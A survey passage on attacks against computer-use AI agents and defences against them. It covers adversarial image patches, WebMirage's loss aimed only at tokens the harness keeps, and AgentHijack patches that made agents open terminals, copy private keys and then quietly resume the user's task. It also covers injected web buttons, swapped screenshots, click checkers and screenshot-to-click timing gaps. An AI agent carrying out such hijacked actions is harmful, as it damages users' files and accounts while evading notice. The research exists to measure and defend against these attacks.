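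*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. The attacker wants a model that is shown one picture to describe a second. The attack uses five public models that turn images into lists of numbers, and changes the first picture by up to 16 levels until its numbers resemble those of the second. It matches the pictures as wholes and part by part. It also varies brightness and colour balance so that the changes don't depend on the quirks of one model.

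The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time across six commercial models. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried it on five newer models, where its average success rate was 66.7%.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |

These success rates are high enough to show that hidden weights don't protect a model from altered images in general. But the standard for success was much looser than in Aichberger and colleagues' study. The model captioned the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two captions were. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success, which roughly means that the captions had the same main subject. The model also received the altered picture by itself, not as part of a busy screenshot.

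An attacker could use this to make an agent mistake one product for another, but none of these studies shows a patch making a closed model write a particular program. The earlier attack on web agents through CLIP, which works on the same principle, achieved the attacker's goal in only 10% of cases when GPT-4o had no separate captions.

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds visible, harmless-looking icons to a screenshot so that the agent clicks in the wrong place. The attacker doesn't need access to model weights. Icons chosen by trial and error on either of two models worked almost equally well on other models, with a difference of about one percentage point. Different models have learned similar meanings for icons, so an attack that uses those meanings can work across models. A pattern that makes a model output an exact string, however, relies on details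 that even closely related models may not share.

### Blurring, recompression and cropping

An agent could also alter each screenshot slightly before the model receives it, which might stop the attacker's computed patch from working. Aichberger and colleagues suggest blurring, recompression, random cropping and other random changes. They didn't test any of these, and they warn that such changes could make the agent less accurate.

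Blurring averages neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding can erase small changes to the picture, but it can also erase the thin strokes of small text.

Han and colleagues processed every product image on the page to measure both how well a defence protects the agent and how it affects accuracy. Accuracy without a defence is 100% because they used only tasks the agent had already completed.

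| Processing | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, up to 8 levels | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16 levels | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Slight blurring doesn't hurt the agent's task performance, but most attacks still work. The stronger noise halves the attack success rate, but it also makes the agent fail about four in ten tasks.

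*MissClick* (2026) reports much better results for defences against attacks on OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that locate elements on a screen. JPEG compression at the same quality, or a slight blur, cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen point to below 5%. For attacks that only had to cause a wrong click, the rate fell from over 70% to below 21%. The defences lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points for OS-Atlas and by less than one for UGround. Perhaps Han and colleagues' images are more resistant because they were optimised over many versions of a page, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

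The attacker did not plan for the defence in either case, and doing so can make the attack more successful. Lin and colleagues cite a test by Seip and Hein in which JPEG compression cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. The page showed five products, so this was close to the 20% expected by chance, and the defence looked complete. When the attacker included JPEG compression in the optimisation, the rate rose to 53.3%.

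Lin and colleagues found the same thing with stronger compression. They measured how often a model under attack still correctly answered questions about text in photographs. With JPEG compression at quality 20, it answered 70.6% correctly when the attacker had prepared only for quality 60 and above, but 58.5% when the attacker had also prepared for quality 20. Testing against an attacker who doesn't expect the defence therefore measures the defence's best-case performance.

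The strongest defence Lin and colleagues tested was a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. They compared it with simpler methods on the shopping pages, using the attack's large, visible changes.

| Defence | Accuracy lost without an attack | Correct choices under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 85.0% |
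| Best simple method at no higher cost | up to 3.0 points | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 points | 68.3% |

The attacker in this comparison knew the agent's model but not the defence. The sample was only 60 pages, but a gap of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Purifiers usually shrink the picture to 256 by 256 pixels first, which is very poorly suited to an agent. Shrinking lowered accuracy on the questions about text by 35.7 points. Processing the picture at full size in overlapping tiles lowered it by only 4.0 points, but the purifier had to run 20 times on each picture, with the results combined by vote.

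The method is also slow. It used four runs per screenshot, and each took about a second on a shopping page of just 960 by 540 pixels. At that rate, a 250-step task would take an extra 17 minutes, and a full-size desktop has several times as many pixels.

Small losses of accuracy also add up over a long task. If a filter caused one unrecoverable mistake in every thousand steps, a 250-step task would fail 22% of the time for that reason alone (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰).

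Attacks that change what a picture appears to show are harder to remove by processing the image. Jia and colleagues tested six defences, applying each to their images before sending them to the six commercial models. In this smaller test, 85.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Even with the best defence, a neural network trained to clean up images, 58.7% succeeded.

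No one seems to have measured the effect of random cropping on agents. It should make a patch computed for one position less effective, since every crop moves the patch within the picture. Seip and Hein's photos, which they optimised for several positions, would probably be less affected. Cropping can also cut off the button that the agent needs. The harness would have to add the crop's offset to every coordinate the model returns, or the clicks would land in the wrong place even without an attack.

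## From the model's reply to an executed command

The harness runs only valid commands, so an attacker can take over the model's reply and still fail to trigger any action. How often this happens depends on the agent's command format and whether the attacker has planned for it.

### Four ways to write a click

Suppose the Submit button on the sign-up page is candidate 14 and its centre is at (720, 610). The table shows how an agent could specify a click on it in each of the four common formats. PyAutoGUI, in the first row, is a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard.

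| Format | Example reply | What the harness keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with a code block | "The form is complete," then a marked block containing `pyautogui.click(720, 610)` | the line of code |
| Numbered choice | "The form is complete, so the next action is click [14]." | click, 14 |
| Coordinates as text | "Submit is at (720, 610)." | 720, 610 |
| Structured tool call | a text part, "The form is complete," and a separate call named `left_click` with the position [720, 610] | the call's name and position |

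The agent in Windows Agent Arena writes Python code as part of a longer reply. The harness looks for the marks that open and close the code block, runs what is between them and ignores the rest. If the marks are missing, it runs nothing. A syntax error prevents the whole program from running, but if a line fails halfway through, the lines before it have already taken effect.

For numbered choices, the harness usually searches the reply with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text to match. Han and colleagues print part of such a harness, which uses letters instead of numbers. It looks for the word "ELEMENT" followed by one or two capital letters, and for "ACTION" followed by a word from a fixed list that includes CLICK and SELECT. In their example, the model's reply also mentions that the user wants a carpet and gives the button's coordinates, but the harness ignores both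 and clicks element A. If the pattern doesn't match, or the label isn't on the current list of candidates, the harness has no command to execute.

Coordinates written as text are the most error-tolerant format. The harness extracts two numbers from the reply, and any two that fit on the screen make a valid click, so a garbled reply may still cause a click somewhere.

With structured tool calls, the explanation and the command arrive as separate parts of the reply. Anthropic's sample harness skips every part that isn't a call and looks up each call's name among its commands. If the name is unknown, the harness runs nothing and sends the model an error message, and the model can try again. A reply with no calls ends the loop, so an attack that only garbles the model's output could make the agent stop early, which is much less serious than making it run an attacker's command.

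OpenAI also supports structured clicks and keystrokes, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends combining a structured call with code. The call permits exactly one argument, a string of code that can contain any program. The sample harness stops the whole run if the model calls anything else.

### Where image attacks fail

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed image attacks from the model's reply to their effect on the computer. They designed patches to make an agent open a terminal (a window for typing commands to the operating system) and enter a command chosen by the attacker. The attacks had 15 goals, such as copying a private key to another folder, changing a settings file, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service.

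The patches appeared on two web pages, a GitHub project page and a copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Each combination of goal and page was tested with four different harmless user requests. With 15 goals, that makes 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 cases per model, or 600 across five open models, all run on isolated machines. The attacker had white-box access and computed a separate patch for each model.

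Liu and colleagues measured success in three ways:

- **Target text:** the model's reply contains the attacker's text in full. Aichberger and colleagues' exact-match scoring works at this level.
- **Accepted action:** the harness extracts the intended actions, opening a terminal and entering the command.
- **Real effect:** a script finds the intended change on the computer at the end, such as the copied key.

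| Model | Target text | Accepted action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Counting only the target text would have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable model, even though the attack never changed anything on its computer.

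A strict harness may explain only part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. The 84.5% comes from an offline test on saved screenshots, while the other two figures come from live runs in which a browser displayed the page. Liu and colleagues say that the browser's rendering, cropping and compression disturb the patch. They also describe cases in which the model produced the target text offline but only a weak action online, such as a single click. In those cases, the live model hadn't written an attack command for the harness to reject.

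The drop from 47.0% to 20.3% is easier to interpret, since both figures come from live runs. The harness accepted the attacker's actions in 282 cases, but in 160 of them the attack had no effect. Sometimes the agent typed into the wrong window, did things in the wrong order or entered an incomplete command. In other cases it lacked permissions or the state of the machine prevented the attack from working. Missing permissions are a real defence, but most of the other failures were the agent's own mistakes.

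The models failed in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or broken fragments instead of commands. EvoCUA-8B kept inspecting the page without acting, and UI-TARS misclicked or repeated itself. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, accounts for 67 of the 122 real effects, and the combined rate for the other four is 11.5%. Qwen3.5-9B ran in the same harness as Qwen3.5-4B, so the harness can't explain why the attack worked four times as often on the smaller model.

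In control tests, random patches didn't reliably produce the target text, and harmless pieces of ordinary screenshots never triggered the attack. In one test, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position it was computed for, but in none of 96 attempts across eight nearby positions. Scrolling the page slightly would probably have made this attack fail.

The choice of user requests may have made the attack easier. All four already required the agent to open a terminal and write something harmless, so the patch only had to change what the agent typed. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a patch could make the agent open a terminal during an unrelated task, such as booking a hotel.

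A 20.3% rate is still serious. In one successful attack, the agent saw the page, opened a terminal, copied the target file into the attacker's folder, and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked would not have noticed that the file had been copied.

### Attempts and completed attacks

The same gap appears when attackers use readable text or deceptive buttons. *WASP*, a benchmark of planted instructions for web agents, reports that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". *RedTeamCUA* (2025) also scores attempted attacks separately from completed ones, and reports how many attacks work in at least one, at least two, or all three runs.

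An attacker can overcome some of this incompetence by writing better instructions. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for injections and adapts them to the agent. Its attacks succeeded from start to finish 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed templates from WASP. The comparison used only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably its attacks can be repeated, not how often it finds one.

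In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites. They recorded whether the agent clicked the attacker's button and whether the attacker's goal, such as a changed account setting, still held when the run ended. A separate check identified cases in which the harmful change happened but was gone by the end. These count as failed attacks, although a setting that was wrong for a few minutes could do real damage.

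Agents clicked on the attacker's pop-ups 52.4% of the time, but the attacks succeeded only 17.1% of the time. GPT-4o clicked 83.3% of the time, and the attacks on it succeeded 42.3% of the time. Across four kinds of attack in web pages, two recent models clicked on the attacker's button less often, GPT-6.1 Sol at most 5.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%.

That is a better kind of protection than incompetence, because it doesn't disappear as agents become more capable. But it didn't block every route of attack. When Huang and colleagues added the attacker's instruction to the user's own request, the attack succeeded about a third of the time on both recent models, though an attacker would need access to the user's text to do this.

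### An attack designed around the harness

Han and colleagues criticized earlier image attacks for targeting the model and ignoring the software that runs before and after it. Their method, WebMirage, changes one picture on a page, such as a product photo or a profile picture, so that the agent clicks the attacker's item instead of the one it would have chosen.

They tested it on four agent configurations and six open models, with 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the childcare site Care.com, and 540 were in a simulated shop. On the public sites, the researchers swapped the picture in their own browser and never uploaded it. They used only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, succeeded and chose an item other than the attacker's. An attack counted as a success if the browser actually clicked the attacker's item.

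The three earlier methods in the comparison have different aims. EIA plants an instruction in the page's text. Wu and colleagues' image attack originally targeted captions. In the two agents that have no captioner, it is instead meant to make the model's explanation favour the attacker's item. Chameleon, which is unrelated to Zeeshan and Satti's image-scaling attack of the same name, aims for one fixed command.

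| Agent | EIA | Wu and colleagues | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered marks | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |
| Average | 6.4% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because Han and colleagues had to adapt them to a new goal. EIA, for example, was designed to steal what a user types into forms. But the gap of more than 70 points is far too large for that alone to explain.

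Chameleon tries to make the model write the same command every time, such as "click [3]", which fails when the page's numbering changes. For WebMirage, Han and colleagues rebuilt the page many times with different neighbouring products and different positions, and in each version they aimed for whichever label the attacker's picture had received. The picture therefore has to make the model choose that item rather than write a particular number.

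They also traced the model's reply through the harness's code to find the words that affect what the browser does. The replies they had been aiming for averaged 88 tokens, and only 9.5 of those mattered. They then restricted the loss to those tokens:

L = −(1/K) × Σ log P(token | text, picture, earlier tokens)

The sum covers only the K tokens that reach the browser. It leaves out the model's explanation, which can have any wording because the harness discards it.

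When the researchers targeted the full reply and changed nothing else, the average success rate fell from 91.9% to 70.4%, and the optimisation never converged within its limit. Modelling the extraction step therefore accounted for about 21 points of the lead over Chameleon, and the other 53 must have other causes. The changing labels are the obvious candidate, but no experiment isolated their effect.

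The 91.9% success rate comes from page layouts that the attacker had used when computing the picture. When the picture appeared beside different items or in a different position, success fell by 2 to 5 points in most categories and by 5 to 8 points for home services. Chameleon's success rate never exceeded 12.5% on new layouts. The size of the picture had a larger effect. In a separate test, WebMirage succeeded 62.8% of the time when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%.

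All of these results assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the agent's code and the model's weights while preparing the picture, but afterwards controls only the picture. This is realistic for someone attacking a popular open-source agent, and Han and colleagues present their results as a worst case. The models tested are also fairly old, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and the study leaves out agents that answer with coordinates, as Claude and Gemini do.

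### Defences that look for the wrong thing

Most WebMirage attacks still worked after slight blurring and compression of the pictures. Han and colleagues also tried three defences that check the agent's input or its actions.

| Defence | What it checks | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| WebSentinel | planted instructions in the page's text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
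| Consistency check | whether captions match the pictures | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard | whether the next action is risky | 100.0% | 91.9% |

These results are unsurprising because the attack contains no planted text and doesn't depend on a caption, and clicking on a product is what a shopping agent is supposed to do. A risk check has nothing to flag unless it also checks whether the product suits the user's request.

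The researchers then tried a defence aimed at the output format. At every step, the harness replaced simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes, so the attacker couldn't know which text the model would have to write. Attack success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agent's accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%.

That is weak evidence for random labels, because an agent that can barely choose anything is also hard to hijack. For two of the five models, the attack's success rate was slightly higher than the agent's normal accuracy. Current models should handle six-character codes much better, so random labels may be worth testing again. They might still fail against attacks like Seip and Hein's, which draw the model's attention to a picture and don't require it to write any particular text.

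### Why one attack succeeds 20% of the time and another 92%

The headline rates of AgentHijack and WebMirage describe very different attacks, although both use computed changes to part of a web page, have white-box access, and count what happens after the model has replied.

| | AgentHijack | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | run a chosen terminal command | get the agent to pick the attacker's item |
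| What the model must write | actions that open a terminal and enter an exact command | a short label and an action |
| Position of the picture | fixed | varies |
| Success means | the computer's state has changed | the browser has clicked the item |
| Average success rate | 20.3% | 91.9% |

The WebMirage attacker only needs the agent, which was already about to click on a product, to click on a different one. The AgentHijack attacker needs the agent to take several correct actions in a row, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the attack.

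The two studies also measure success at different points. Han and colleagues count a click in the browser, which is closer to AgentHijack's accepted actions, at 47.0%, than to its real effects. They followed one agent, SeeAct, to the end of its tasks. The attacker's item was still purchased, booked or hired in 86.9% of runs, compared with 90.0% at selection. Of the 265 runs that went wrong after selection, 240 were stopped by login pages, pop-ups and loading errors. In the other 25, the agent itself strayed from the task.

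Counting at a later stage therefore lowers WebMirage's figure by only about three points but removes more than half of AgentHijack's accepted actions. Once an agent has chosen the wrong product, its ordinary shopping skills help complete the attack. An agent's ordinary skills help much less with a terminal command unrelated to the user's request.

### Do strict formats protect?

A strict format rejects replies that don't fit it. It can't distinguish an honest command from a hijacked one if both are well formed.

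Requiring commands to follow a fixed format gives almost no protection against planted instructions. If the model follows an instruction planted on a web page, it will write the resulting click in the usual format, so the attacker doesn't need to know the format.

Computed patches are more fragile because they push the model towards text it wouldn't normally write. The reply can easily break off or turn into an explanation, as Aguvis-7B's often did, and a strict harness then stops the attack. But strictness works best against an attacker who hasn't studied the harness, and WebMirage's attacker had read the extraction code and benefited from it. Developers can't rely on keeping the format secret, since open-source agents publish theirs and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI document their tool calls.

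A compact format may make attacks easier. WebMirage had to control fewer than ten tokens to hijack a numbered choice, while Aichberger and colleagues' patches had to produce whole programs. But a hijacked choice can only select something on the list, while a hijacked program can do whatever the harness allows.

Some model providers can also force the output to fit a format as the model writes it. This makes agents more reliable, but it might turn some of the malformed replies that now protect users by failing to run into valid commands. None of these studies tested whether it does.

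Another weakness of structured calls is that several programs may parse the same call before it runs. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* that strict validation alone didn't stop attackers who knew about it.

The explanation that the harness discards could be more useful for security than the format. WebMirage controls only the tokens that reach the browser, so the explanation might recommend one carpet while the command clicks on another. Han and colleagues don't report how often that happened. If it is common, comparing the explanation with the command would catch some attacks. Attackers could respond by optimising the explanation too, but they would then have to control the long replies that made optimisation much harder.

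## Action APIs and the gap between seeing and clicking

Once the harness has a valid command, the deterministic action API carries out the matching operation. In Aichberger and colleagues' example, `keyboard.press("enter")` presses the Enter key. The API receives no information about a command's purpose, so it presses Enter whether the user's request or an attacker's web page led the model to write the command.

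The action API specifies only the operation, and its effect depends on the application. Pressing Enter sends the message in a chat window, starts a new line in a text editor and runs the command in a terminal.

The harness can also do more than a command's name suggests. In Google's sample code, the "type" command selects everything in the current field with a Mac shortcut, deletes it, and then types the new text. This is convenient in a search box, but if the cursor is in an online document, it deletes the document's text.

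### The command sets

| Agent or tool | Fixed commands | Free-form code |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Agent Arena | ready-made mouse and keyboard functions | yes, Python |
| Anthropic's tool (August 2026) | 17 | only if the developer adds a separate command-line tool |
| OpenAI's computer tool | 9 | no |
| OpenAI's code execution | none except "run this code" | yes, Python or JavaScript |
| Google's tool for Gemini | 20 in a browser, 17 on a desktop, 10 on a phone | no |

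A longer list of commands doesn't necessarily let an agent do more. Anthropic has separate commands for right, middle and triple clicks, and for pressing and releasing the mouse button. OpenAI has nine commands: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, key press, type, wait and screenshot. Its click command takes the mouse button as a setting. Either list is enough to operate almost any program with a window.

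Google's browser list also has a command that opens a given web address, and its phone list has one that opens an app by name. These are easier to check than clicks, because the command contains the address or name, and the harness can compare it with a list of approved sites or apps. But blocking the command doesn't block the site, because the agent can still click on the address bar and type the address.

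If an agent can write free-form code, one call can combine several actions with loops and conditions. A Python program can normally also read files and open network connections without using the mouse, so the environment that runs it has to limit what it can do.

### How much one reply can do

If the harness accepts free-form code, an attacker who controls a single reply from the model can make it a complete program, like the ones Aichberger and colleagues' patches produced. If the harness accepts only one fixed command per reply, the attacker gets one click or one piece of typing. Opening a terminal and running something in it would take several hijacked replies in a row. The model would receive a new screenshot before each one, and might notice a terminal that has nothing to do with the user's sign-up page.

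Batches of actions remove much of this protection, because one reply can then open the terminal, type and press Enter. Anthropic warns that a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn, and tells developers who require human approval to request it before each command rather than each reply. Developers can also limit Claude to one command per reply, but this requires more calls to the model. OpenAI's computer tool and Gemini can also return several actions at once.

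Sometimes one command is all the attacker needs. A click on "Place order" or "Delete account" may do the whole damage.

A fixed command set also doesn't stop the agent from using a terminal. If the desktop has one, the agent can open it with a click or a keyboard shortcut, and the API handles a shell command the same way it handles a name typed into a form. The AgentHijack patches worked this way. Anthropic and Google both let developers switch off individual commands, but removing the typing command may not be enough, since many desktops have an on-screen keyboard that responds to clicks. Giving the agent a machine without a terminal is more reliable.

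A developer who knows the task in advance can set much tighter limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent has to reveal the pickup details for a parcel, and the harness accepts only screenshots and left clicks inside one control. In another, the agent can type only the name "Mira" and only into one field. A general-purpose assistant can't have rules like these, because nobody knows beforehand which buttons it will need.

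### Why click(450, 320) can't be judged by itself

The command `delete_file("taxes.pdf")` contains both the operation and the object, so a simple rule against deleting files can block it. With `click(450, 320)`, which contains only coordinates, the effect depends on what is on the screen at that moment. The click might press Save, press Delete or land on an empty part of the desktop.

Applying a rule about clicks therefore requires a screenshot and some way to identify what is at the clicked position. The agent's own model is a weak choice for this, because if it mistook Delete for Save when it chose the click, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the click.

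The same problem affects audits. A log that records only the coordinates is almost useless, and adding the model's screenshot helps only if that screenshot was accurate.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the computer's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because someone else gets it to use its legitimate authority on the wrong object.

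Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, apply the idea to computer-use agents. The agent has permission to click on anything its user could, and it chooses the object from a picture. Suppose the model receives a screenshot s′ and picks coordinates for the element it perceives there. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

element at those coordinates on the real screen ≠ element the model meant to click

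Liu and colleagues give three causes. The model can misplace the click, a compromised harness can alter the screenshot, or the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. (A harness that forgets to convert coordinates after resizing causes the same mismatch, though the model's perception isn't at fault.)

It makes sense to group these causes because they all lead to a wrong click, and an investigator who finds that click in a log may be unable to tell which cause produced it. But they need different defences. Better models should reduce misplaced clicks but can do very little about a screenshot that is false or out of date.

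### How often do agents misclick?

Liu and colleagues state that 56.7% of computer-use agents' actions miss their target. Much of their argument depends on this figure, including the claim that an attack would be indistinguishable from ordinary mistakes.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends OSWorld so that agents can call software tools as well as use the mouse and keyboard. The project's page lists three key metrics, which are the share of tasks completed, how often the agent correctly decides whether to use a tool, and the average number of steps, but it does not include the rate of missed clicks among them.

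The 56.7% figure probably comes from the task scores. In an earlier copy of the *OSWorld-MCP* results, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 43.3% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps, which means it failed to complete 56.7%. A task can fail because of bad planning, missing knowledge or running out of steps, even if every click lands where the model intended.

A missed-click rate of 56.7% would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. At that rate, ten clicks in a row would all land only 0.433¹⁰ = 0.02% of the time. In the current *OSWorld-MCP* table, Claude Sonnet 4 completes 45.0% of the tasks, with an average of 20 actions per completed task. Some of those actions weren't clicks, and agents can retry after a miss, but an agent that missed most of its clicks would still complete far fewer tasks, so the 56.7% shouldn't be used as a measure of misclicks.

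Liu and colleagues also argue that better models won't solve the problem. They cite ScreenSpot-Pro, the test with tiny icons, where GPT-4o scored 0.8%, OS-Atlas 18.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model they list, 43.6%. They add that UI-TARS-72B scored 42.5% on OSWorld.

These are old models, and the numbers look more like rapid progress than a plateau. In mid-2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4% on OSWorld and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. OSWorld measures completed tasks, not clicks, so these scores don't replace the ScreenSpot-Pro ones, but they do set a rough floor for click accuracy. If a task took ten clicks and the agent could never recover from a miss, an 83.4% success rate would require each click to land 98.2% of the time (0.982¹⁰ = 0.834). Agents do recover from some misses, so the true figure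 could be lower, but it can't be anywhere near 43%. Qian's audit of failed runs also suggests that clicks are more accurate than that, since misplaced clicks were not the main problem.

So the claim looks outdated for misplaced clicks on ordinary screens, though agents may still struggle to click tiny icons in professional software. Even at 99% accuracy, an agent that clicked 250 times would misplace two or three clicks. Most would do no harm, but a page's owner could put a harmful button beside the one the agent needs.

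### The altered screenshot

Liu and colleagues built a mock dashboard for a company's security team to demonstrate the danger of altered screenshots. The dashboard has a routine button for acknowledging an alert and a restricted one for resetting login credentials. A compromised harness swaps the images of the two buttons before passing the screenshot to the model. The model would then aim for the routine button but give the coordinates of the restricted one. The swap takes only a few lines of image-editing code and no knowledge of the model, and it leaves no visible flaws because every pixel comes from the real program.

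The demonstration used a script in place of a model. The script clicked at the coordinates a model would presumably have chosen, and the dashboard opened its confirmation box for resetting credentials. This proves that the coordinates lead to the wrong button, which was hardly in doubt, but it assumes that a model would be fooled. That is a reasonable assumption, since nothing in the picture would reveal the swap.

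An attacker who controls the harness doesn't need to fool the model, but swapping the screenshot helps hide the attack. The log would show a sensible explanation from the model, a screenshot that matches it and a click in the right place. To find the swap, an investigator would need a second screenshot taken from the display without going through the harness.

### A checker outside the agent

Liu and colleagues also built a checker that runs outside the agent and inspects each click before it happens. It has two channels:

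- The image channel cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with two sets of reference pictures, one of permitted controls and one of restricted controls.
- The text channel compares the model's written reasoning with descriptions of acceptable and dangerous actions.

In the basic version, the checker blocks the click if the closest match in either channel is on the restricted side. It uses a small model and takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre chip.

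The main test used 260 real screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, which makes 1,040 cases. The best version let the image channel decide and used the text channel only to block additional clicks. It caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, for an F1 score of 0.915. F1 combines precision (the share of blocked clicks that really were wrong) with recall (the share of wrong clicks that the checker blocked):

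F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

That score is less impressive than it sounds because three-quarters of the test clicks were wrong. A checker that blocked every click would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.857. Real agents make far fewer mistakes. If 1% of clicks were wrong, the checker would block about 13 correct clicks for every wrong one. At that rate, it would block about 28 correct clicks in a 250-click task.

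The image channel detected nothing in a separate test with neutral buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". Half of the 20 scenarios were dangerous, but the buttons looked the same in both halves. The text channel classified all 20 correctly, but the reasoning in the dangerous scenarios made the purpose obvious. For example, one scenario involved sending stolen API keys, while its harmless counterpart involved sending a weekly status report. A model deceived by an attacker would probably write innocent-sounding reasoning.

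This gap could let visual confused deputy errors through. If the model means to press one plain grey button and hits another, its reasoning and the button it hits both look harmless, so both channels could miss the error. The checker did block the swapped credentials button, but that button was styled to look dangerous.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of the checker's limits. It can't detect harm in typed text, such as the body of an email or a terminal command, and it doesn't track a series of clicks that are harmless individually but harmful together. It recognises only the kinds of buttons and intentions in its reference sets, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker trying to fool it. In a test based on 13 scenarios from an earlier safety benchmark, it blocked all seven harmful ones, but by their own assessment only one was a real mismatch between intention and target.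 The other six had buttons that the checker would have blocked anyway. It also blocked two legitimate actions, sending an email and deleting files at the user's request.

They claim protection against misplaced clicks and, in part, against altered screenshots. They don't claim any against a screen that changes after the screenshot.

### A late advertisement

No attacker is needed for that last problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, observed it on the homepage of Forbes, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page. With illustrative times and positions, the sequence goes like this:

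| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The harness takes a screenshot, with a link to continue reading at (700, 500). |
| 2 seconds | An advertisement loads and covers the link. |
| 6.5 seconds | The model's reply arrives, and the harness clicks at (700, 500). |
| 7 seconds | The browser opens the advertiser's site. |

The model identified the link correctly, the coordinates were accurate, and the API executed the command as given. A person would have noticed the advertisement and closed it.

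Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It is an old problem in operating systems. For example, an attacker can replace a file after a program checks that it is allowed to open the file but before it does so. With an agent, an attacker can change the screen between the screenshot (the check) and the click (the use).

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The mean was 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small and comes from one machine, and a faster model would narrow the gap. But a window or an advertisement can appear in a few hundredths of a second, so even a much shorter gap would leave time for the screen to change before the click.

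### Batches lengthen the gap

In a batch, every action depends on the same screenshot, so later actions use an older picture:

age of the picture at action k = the model's thinking time + the time taken by the k − 1 earlier actions

Google's sample harness waits up to five seconds after each action for the page to load, then one more second. If the model returns five actions after 6.5 seconds, the harness runs the fifth between 10.5 and about 30 seconds after the screenshot. Anthropic's "wait" command can pause for up to 300 seconds, so a later action in the same batch could be based on a screenshot more than five minutes old.

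The missing screenshots probably matter more than the extra seconds. If the agent took its five actions one at a time, each would still rely on a screenshot several seconds old, but a later screenshot would show the model an advertisement that appeared after the second action. In a batch, the remaining actions run without that screenshot. Stopping a batch at the first failure doesn't help much, because the harness counts a click on an advertisement as successful.

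A script can widen the gap between seeing and clicking by running many actions without checking the screen. It can also narrow the gap by testing whether a button is still there and pressing it a few milliseconds later, without waiting for the model. OpenAI advises checking the screen after every short group of actions.

Asking the user for approval also lengthens the gap, and the page can change while the user reads the question. Google's example instructions therefore include a reminder to get the latest screen after the user confirms.

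### Deliberate timing attacks

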